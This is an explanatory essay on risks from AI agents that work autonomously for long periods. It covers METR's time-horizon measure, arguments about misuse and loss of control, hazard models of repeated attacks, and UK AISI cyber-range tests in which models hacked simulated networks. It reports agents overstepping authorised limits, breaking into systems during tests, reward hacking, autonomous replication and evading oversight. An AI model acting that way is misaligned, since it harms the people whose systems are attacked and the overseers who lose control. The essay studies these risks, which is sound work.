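# Risks from AI agents that can work alone for hours or days

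## How is the length of an agent's autonomous work measured, and how fast is it growing?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model reads an instruction and writes a command, such as one to open a file, run a test or fetch a web page. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, executes the command and returns the output to the model as text. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model marks the job as finished or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text. Claude Code and Codex, programming products of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds.

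Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes. It runs the program, reads the error message, opens the file at fault, changes a line and runs the program again, but gets a different error. The right next step depends on everything it has tried so far, and an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* started from the observation that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

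By late 2026 the best agents could finish some software jobs that would take a skilled person a working week. Some researchers think this makes serious harm more likely, either because people will direct agents to do damage (misuse) or because agents will pursue goals that neither their developers nor their users wanted (misalignment). Sceptics answer that test results overstate what agents can do. Much of the argument on both sides relies on METR's "time horizon", a measurement that is easy to misread.

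### Human time, running time and time before a person steps in

A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long a human expert needs. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

An agent's running time, meaning how long it works by the clock, is different from its time horizon. METR reports on its web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore work for well under an hour. Running time can also exceed the horizon. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked on one job for about seven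 hours, yet the older of two estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives that model a horizon of 86 minutes.

Autonomy can also be measured by how long an agent works before someone interrupts, corrects or approves its work. That depends on the agent's permissions and its user's trust, as well as its skill. METR's tasks don't measure this, because none of them involves interaction with a person. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily reduce supervision in proportion. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) noted that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

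### From timed experts to a fitted curve

The January 2026 version of METR's test suite, version 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n completion times), so one very slow attempt affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average. Where there is no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. In *On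 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as lacking a usable timing.

Next, METR tests the agents. It picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks, then has each agent attempt every task in the main set about six times. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a task marked as solved without doing it as intended, and change the score where necessary.

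METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones when plotted against the logarithm of human time:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half. The slope k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by 2^k. A program searches for the h and k that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle cannot dominate the result.

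METR estimates its margin of error by randomly resampling its data many times (task families, then tasks, then runs) and refitting the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates is the confidence interval.

The logistic curve does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the same method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve's shape as a convenience and warns that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. The second warning is supported by METR's follow-up work, where horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

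### A worked case: GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is long out of date but makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, relayed METR's two figures for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first gives h = 137 minutes. For the second, P is 0.8 when (25/137)^k equals one quarter, so

k = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.8

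Given both numbers, the formula predicts the success rate for a task of any length. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 3.5 times the horizon. Raising 3.5 to the power k gives about 2.8, and 1/(1 + 2.8) is about 26%. The same calculation gives 66% for a one-hour task. The predicted success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. A model "with a two-hour horizon" should finish about one in four eight-hour tasks and fail about one in three tasks that take an expert an hour.

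Extrapolating the formula to 99% reliability gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute, but that number is not credible. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Even the 80% horizon is partly a by-product of the 50% one, because two parameters have to describe the whole curve. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on the hardest tasks.

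An agent with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had a 50% chance on every task, six runs of one task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with the 60% or so that they would expect from independent runs. A model's horizon therefore reflects which tasks it can do more than luck, and retrying a failed task helps less than "50%" would suggest.

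### How fast the horizon has grown

When METR published the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of a little under an hour. Frontier models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228, and recalculated the trend. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them.

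| Models counted | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days [162–223] | 197 days (original estimates for the oldest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Reading down either column, growth looks faster the later the starting point. Reading across, part of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks, since the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones:

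| Model | Horizon, original suite (minutes) | Horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

GPT-5 did not improve between the two columns. METR says the difference arose because the added tasks probably come from a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the trend applies to a particular set of tasks. Using the revised horizon with the old slope raises the figure for an eight-hour task in the worked case from 26% to 34%.

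Then the models began to exceed what the task suite could reliably measure. In early March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the point estimate literally (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

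To address the ceiling of its old task suite, METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than any in the old suite. It also adds open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from the technology news site The Information, according to which recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

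With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that version 1.1 already gave for models since 2023. The November figure is therefore good evidence that the fast trend of recent years has continued beyond the longest horizons the old suite could measure, but weak evidence that growth has sped up again.

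### How firm the numbers are

Only 31 of the tasks in version 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model does that well, few failures are left to show where its success rate drops below 50%, so the estimate of that point starts to depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

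Horizon estimates depend on the curve fitted to a model's results. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons. The note also describes a mistake in the fitting procedure, since corrected. Fixing it cut recent horizons by up to a fifth.

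The choice of tasks can matter just as much. When METR dropped the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects noise from the small number of tasks. That is plausible, since most other models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%, but it means that a few tasks can account for nearly five hours of a headline figure.

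The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. The largest of a set of noisy measurements tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would shorten the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Nearly all of these adjustments leave the estimate inside the published interval, partly because the intervals are wide.

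In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption of METR's method, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Under that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, using one flexible curve shared by all 26 models. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that flat range are about equally hard for an AI regardless of how long they take a person, so a modest improvement can move a model's horizon from one end of it to the other. Their version predicted results on held-out task families better than the baseline on all twelve scores they computed, and much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

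This casts more doubt on the interpretation of the chart's middle than on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability score without converting it to human time, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. Whatever the tests measure has risen steadily, even if "minutes of human work" is a poor name for it in places.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reached a compatible conclusion by rerunning the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%. That change is in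 the opposite direction to METR's own noise correction, so it is hard to tell whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

The growth trend can hold even when the individual horizons are wrong. If every task really takes half as long as its label, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons equals only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November pace. Such an error matters a great deal when judging whether a given model can do a 10-hour or a 25-hour task, but very little when estimating roughly when models will handle month-long tasks, provided the trend continues.

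An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task could distort the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the concern that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related concern that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but the available data cannot test this. I think timing more experts would close both gaps in the evidence, at considerable expense.

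Extrapolating the trend is less reliable than measuring it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data, and they matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Cotra's forecasts show that prediction is hard even from inside METR. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, the forecast had risen to over 100 hours. The working week that METR reported in November is near the top of the January range and well below the March figure, although the tasks had changed in between.

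Cotra also doubts that task length is still a meaningful measure for projects this long. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last, but they can split a month-long software project fairly well and should nearly always be able to split one that takes several years. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most very long projects are bundles of jobs lasting a few weeks at most, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work and keep good enough records for one another might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this may work for a surprisingly large class of software but probably won't fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that written tickets don't capture.

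## Why might longer autonomous work lead to serious harm?

A longer time horizon does no damage by itself. An agent that can do a week of software work will usually spend that week on software that somebody wanted. To get from longer horizons to serious harm, the argument needs five premises:

1. Many seriously harmful projects are long chains of steps, each depending on the ones before it.
2. Skilled labour is one of the things that limits such projects.
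3. Agents can complete ever longer chains.
4. Longer runs leave fewer checkpoints, meaning points at which an agent must wait for a person to review or approve its work.
5. Someone who controls an agent, or the agent itself, has a reason to do harm.

### What each premise needs

Breaking into a company's network fits the first premise well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers and policy advisers, describes a typical attack as a sequence in which attackers pick a target and find a weakness, develop a way in, keep their access, and then steal or destroy what they came for. An attack that stops partway usually achieves much less. But plenty of harm, such as that caused by a single fraudulent email, doesn't require a long chain of steps, and the argument has little bearing on it.

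The second premise holds only if would-be attackers lack skilled people, and not just money, materials or nerve. That is more plausible for cyberattacks, which need little besides computers and expertise, than for weapons that must be built in a laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, full automation would remove the human bottleneck in cyberattacks and could let attackers work on a much greater scale. Defenders get the same extra labour, though, and the report leaves open which side gains more. It does note that attackers can use any AI tool that works, while defenders of critical systems need some assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it.

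The growth in time horizons is the main evidence for the third premise, but nobody was trying to stop the agent in METR's tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents still struggled in messier settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to find the information they needed themselves. A defended network is that kind of setting. The paper's review of failed runs also found that newer models had become much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. That matters for long chains of steps, because an agent that notices and fixes an error may still complete the project.

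Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the international report, stated the fourth premise directly: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." In the same discussion, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, he contrasted chatbots, which keep a person in the loop, with agents that can work on a problem for "hours, days". But operators choose how often an agent stops for review, and a company could require approval every hour of a week-long run. The premise assumes that companies will choose fewer checkpoints, and they have a motive to, because waiting for a reviewer gives up much of the time the agent saves. It also assumes that the skipped reviews would have caught the problem. Because agents work several times faster than people, one unreviewed hour can include work that would take a person most of a day.

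The fifth premise is true of some people but much less certain of agents. An agent has a "reason" if it is misaligned and doing damage furthers what it is pursuing, even if it has no wishes or feelings. Accidents don't require a reason, so someone who worries mainly about accidents can drop this premise.

### How researchers came to make the argument

Researchers were making versions of this argument before agents could do much of what it describes. When Chan, Salganik and colleagues wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), the leading examples were game-playing programs, recommendation algorithms and early experiments that strung together calls to GPT-4. They named four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without detailed instructions on how, its actions affect the world with no person in between, it behaves as if built to achieve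 a measurable objective, and it plans over a long period. They did not consider running for a long time without an operator enough on its own, because many factory robots do that while affecting only the product they are making.

Chan and colleagues expected mostly slow, diffuse harms. Their examples included evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have pushed up housing costs across the United States, and the incentive for a recommendation system to change its users' preferences in ways that improve the metrics it optimizes. They also considered the objection that companies would avoid deploying unreliable systems, but judged that hype and commercial pressure would lead companies to deploy them anyway. That judgement has held up well, since companies now sell such agents as ordinary products. They said they were not claiming that significantly more agentic systems would come soon.

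Later in 2023, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, developed a test for this worry. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's combined ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They were concerned because a system that can spread beyond human control is very hard to set limits on. An evaluator would have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, whether people had sent it out to do harm or it had gone wrong by itself. The definition did not require an agent to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), because a person might leak or steal them first.

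In 2023, researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them twelve tasks, all of which the researchers thought were easier than replicating in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the most instructive failure, an agent had to obtain a consenting student's university password by email. It took more than a hundred actions over more than a dozen subtasks, but early on it had researched a different person with the same name, and it based the email on those findings. These results are now out of date as a guide to what agents can do, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists autonomous replication among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

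In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued against building the most autonomous agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They described five levels of system. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then also decides how to use a tool, then also controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond the constraints its makers set. The researchers argued that risks to people rise as users give up control, and they preferred semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They based this on a review of products and literature, sorted by values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and did not count harms at each level. Their scale also measures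 how much of the program the model controls, not how long it works, so it supports the premise about checkpoints more than the one about longer chains.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments and published in February 2026, included this argument but said that agents could not reliably execute long, multi-stage attacks because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. That assessment is already out of date. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, describes a series of disclosures by AI developers between May and September 2026, including one about agents that had broken into another organisation's production systems during an internal test.

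### Means, motive and opportunity

The five premises can be grouped under means, motive and opportunity, the three things criminal investigators look for in a suspect. The first three premises concern means: what harmful projects require, and whether agents can supply it. Motive is the reason to do harm, and opportunity is the lack of checkpoints, together with whatever access the agent has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same conditions for loss of control as sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides access and opportunity. Harm requires all three, so removing any one would prevent it.

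Bouke expresses part of the scheme as a product. The chance that an agent oversteps its authorised limits on a given attempt, with real effect, is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries to overstep and b is the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. If an agent tries on 2% of attempts and the environment allows half of these, e is 1%. Better training might halve a, and tighter permissions might halve b, with the same benefit. The two factors are not fully separable, because what an agent tries depends partly on what is within its reach.

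In 20 of the 22 public incidents that Bouke audited, the environment let the unauthorised action take effect. This probably overstates how permissive environments generally are, since attempts blocked by a firewall are less likely to become public. Bouke also cites a more informative experiment. Over 1,800 runs, agents caused unauthorised effects only when their constraints had weakened and they also had an opportunity, and restoring the constraints eliminated these effects.

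### Four routes to harm

Misuse is the most direct route to serious harm, because a person with bad intentions supplies the motive and can remove their own checkpoints. The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, that attackers lack skilled labour. An intelligence service with hundreds of trained hackers has less to gain from agents than a small gang does. Misuse is also possible before agents can run alone for days, because a person can do the planning and hand over one stage at a time. Longer runs mainly add scale, since somebody who has to step in only once a day can direct far more operations at once than somebody who has to step in every ten minutes.

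An agent can also cause an accident during legitimate work, for example by deleting the wrong database. The fourth premise matters most here, because a reviewer could stop many such errors before they took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents' failures could cause harm "with no opportunity for human intervention", and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way.

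An agent may overstep its limits because it cannot finish the job within them, a failure that falls somewhere between accident and misalignment. A longer run allows more attempts, and each one is another chance to overstep. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts, any of which can end it. Suppose the task is impossible, and on each attempt the agent has a 1% chance of overstepping and a 4% chance of stopping safely. The chance that it has overstepped is 8% after ten attempts and levels off at 20%, because overstepping makes up a fifth of the 5% chance that an attempt ends the run. An operator willing to accept a 5% risk would have to cap the run at five attempts. If the agent never stops by itself, the risk is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, and keeps rising towards 100%. These rates are invented, but they show why a willingness to give up matters so much in an agent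 that can keep going for days.

Agents might also escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This risk depends mostly on the stronger form of the fifth premise, that the agent itself has a lasting tendency to evade oversight. Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control. Some of those the report cites find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could lose control by handing it over passively, or because somebody deliberately releases a highly agentic system. After a deliberate release, the agent's own motives matter less than whether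 it can keep itself running, which ARC Evals set out to test.

The last route is the automation of AI research. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over most AI research and help build better systems, which speed up the research further. Capabilities could then advance faster than safeguards, which would make the other three routes more dangerous before anybody had prepared for them. This route depends most on the third premise, because agents would have to complete whole research projects, including the open-ended parts, at which they were weaker in METR's November tests.

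It also depends on two claims that are not on the list: that AI research is limited more by researchers' labour than by computing power for experiments, and that agents will speed up work on capabilities more than work on safeguards. 80,000 Hours emphasises that developers can easily copy an AI worker, and cites estimates that they could run between thousands and hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer at once. We can infer little from such a wide range about how fast the loop would run.

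### How long chains and repeated tries change the odds

The first and third premises pull against each other. If harmful projects are long chains, their length is itself a protection, because an agent has more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to put numbers on this. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant per minute of the time a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

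P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t and h mean the same as in METR's formula. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as would happen if the task consisted of independent steps that all had to succeed. An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes a one-hour step about 93.3% of the time, so it completes forty such steps in a row about 1/16 of the time (0.933^40). The formula gives the same answer for a 40-hour operation, which is four half-lives long. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, but did not run a formal statistical comparison and called the result suggestive.

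Failing fifteen times out of sixteen sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. The chance that at least one of twenty independent tries succeeds is

1 − (15/16)^20 ≈ 72%

Now suppose that each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then end the operation for good. A try succeeds 6.25% of the time, fails and raises the alarm 18.75% of the time, and fails unnoticed the remaining 75% of the time. An unnoticed failure only postpones the result. The eventual chance of success is therefore its share of the two results that end the operation:

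0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.1875) = 25%

In Bouke's model, with the defenders' intervention counted as one of the ways a run can end, the attacker's chance of success reaches 19% after five tries and never exceeds 25%, however many more they make.

The same sums for other horizons show what longer autonomy would change:

| Agent's 50% horizon | One try at a 40-hour operation | Twenty tries, no detection | Unlimited tries, 20% of failures raise the alarm |
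| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | 0.4% | 7.5% | 2% |
| 10 hours | 6% | 72% | 25% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 40 hours | 50% | over 99.9% | 83% |

If an agent can fail without consequences, it can keep trying, and even one that is far from reliable will probably succeed. When a failure could expose the agent, its success rate on a single try matters much more. Doubling its time horizon from 10 hours to 20 raises its maximum chance of eventually succeeding from 25% to 63%, while halving the defenders' chance of noticing a failure raises it only to 40%. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, such a doubling takes about four months.

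The example assumes that an attack on a live network fails at the same rate as a test task of the same length, and that a failed attempt does the attacker no harm and leaves the target unchanged. It also assumes that defenders notice only failures, although a successful intrusion involves many actions they could detect, and that they always stop the operation once alerted.

It also assumes a constant hazard rate, which Ord no longer thinks is right. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

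P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives Ord's original model, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls over time. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and took 0.6 as typical. At that value, an agent with a 10-hour horizon would complete the 40-hour operation about 20% of the time instead of 6%, and the ceiling with detection would rise from 25% to 56%. With k at 0.9, the chance of completing the operation on a single try would be only 9%.

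The revised formula predicts lower reliability on short tasks. An agent with a 10-hour horizon is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes if the hazard is constant, but only up to about half a minute if k is 0.6. The data are not sufficient to determine which curve is right at these extremes. When Hamilton compared the new formula with METR's logistic curve, each was the better fit for seven of the models.

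Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that curves of this kind cannot reveal how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard, high for some and low for others. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the low-hazard ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than a single constant hazard would predict. The pooled curve then suggests that agents become more reliable as they work, even if none does. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

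Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to 48. A second model showed a larger drop at longer lengths. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. Small models doing arithmetic are very different from frontier agents attacking a network, but the result suggests that a 40-hour operation may be harder than forty one-hour jobs in a row.

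The pooled curve is enough to estimate the average success rate over many different operations, but the chance of success from repeated tries at one operation depends heavily on whether tasks differ in difficulty. The 72% figure for twenty tries assumes that each try has the same, independent chance of success, but a model's runs at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. In the extreme case, the agent can always complete one operation in sixteen and can never complete the other fifteen. Twenty tries at the same target would then have the same average chance of success as a single try, 1 in 16.

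According to Bouke, a shared environment, the difficulty of a common task, and a common model can all make the outcomes of different runs depend on each other. If tries aren't independent, a 1-in-16 chance of success per try means only that the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is between 6% and 100%. Dependence can also help the attacker, because agents may pass on what they learned from a failed attempt.

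An attacker who doesn't mind which company gets hurt can avoid the problem by trying twenty targets once each. This restores the 72% even in the extreme case, provided the targets don't all share the same defences. Unless defenders warn one another, an alarm at one company also ends only the attack on that company. Detection therefore protects a single well-watched network better than it stops an attacker from getting into at least one network.

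## Can agents carry out long cyberattacks for people who mean harm?

Researchers have measured cyberattacks better than any other form of misuse, and the features that make them easy to measure also make them well suited to agents. An attacker usually learns within seconds whether a password works, so an agent gets clear feedback, which it lacks in messier work. Everything happens on computers, so the agent needs no materials or physical help from people. A failed attempt wastes little besides computing power, unless it alerts the defenders.

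The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests only one skill, and breaking into a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish.

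### The first ranges

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

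If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing three times in ten would imply a success rate of about 96% per step (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3). A rate of 98.4% would be enough to finish six times in ten. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer Mythos was better at this range, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

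The newer version of Mythos also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

Both networks were easy targets because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access.

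### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether a model can find its own way through a company network whose design security experts have reviewed. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

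On 1 December 2026, AISI, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, with no human help:

| Model | Runs solved | Median running time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

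A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in many headlines was the time for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. At $168 per attack, attacking a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000.

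Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But even 78% would be well above what any model had achieved on The Last Ones, and AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder.

The result is difficult to convert into a time horizon. Some coverage compared the five-hour run with AISI's five months of work, but AISI spent those months building the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A proper comparison would need timings of human attackers on the same range. AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its predecessors.

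How the models got in may matter more than how fast they did it. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. Defences against known techniques can stop an attacker who only repeats them, but one who can do original security research is harder to prepare for.

Four conditions of the test limit what it can tell us about real attacks:

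- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

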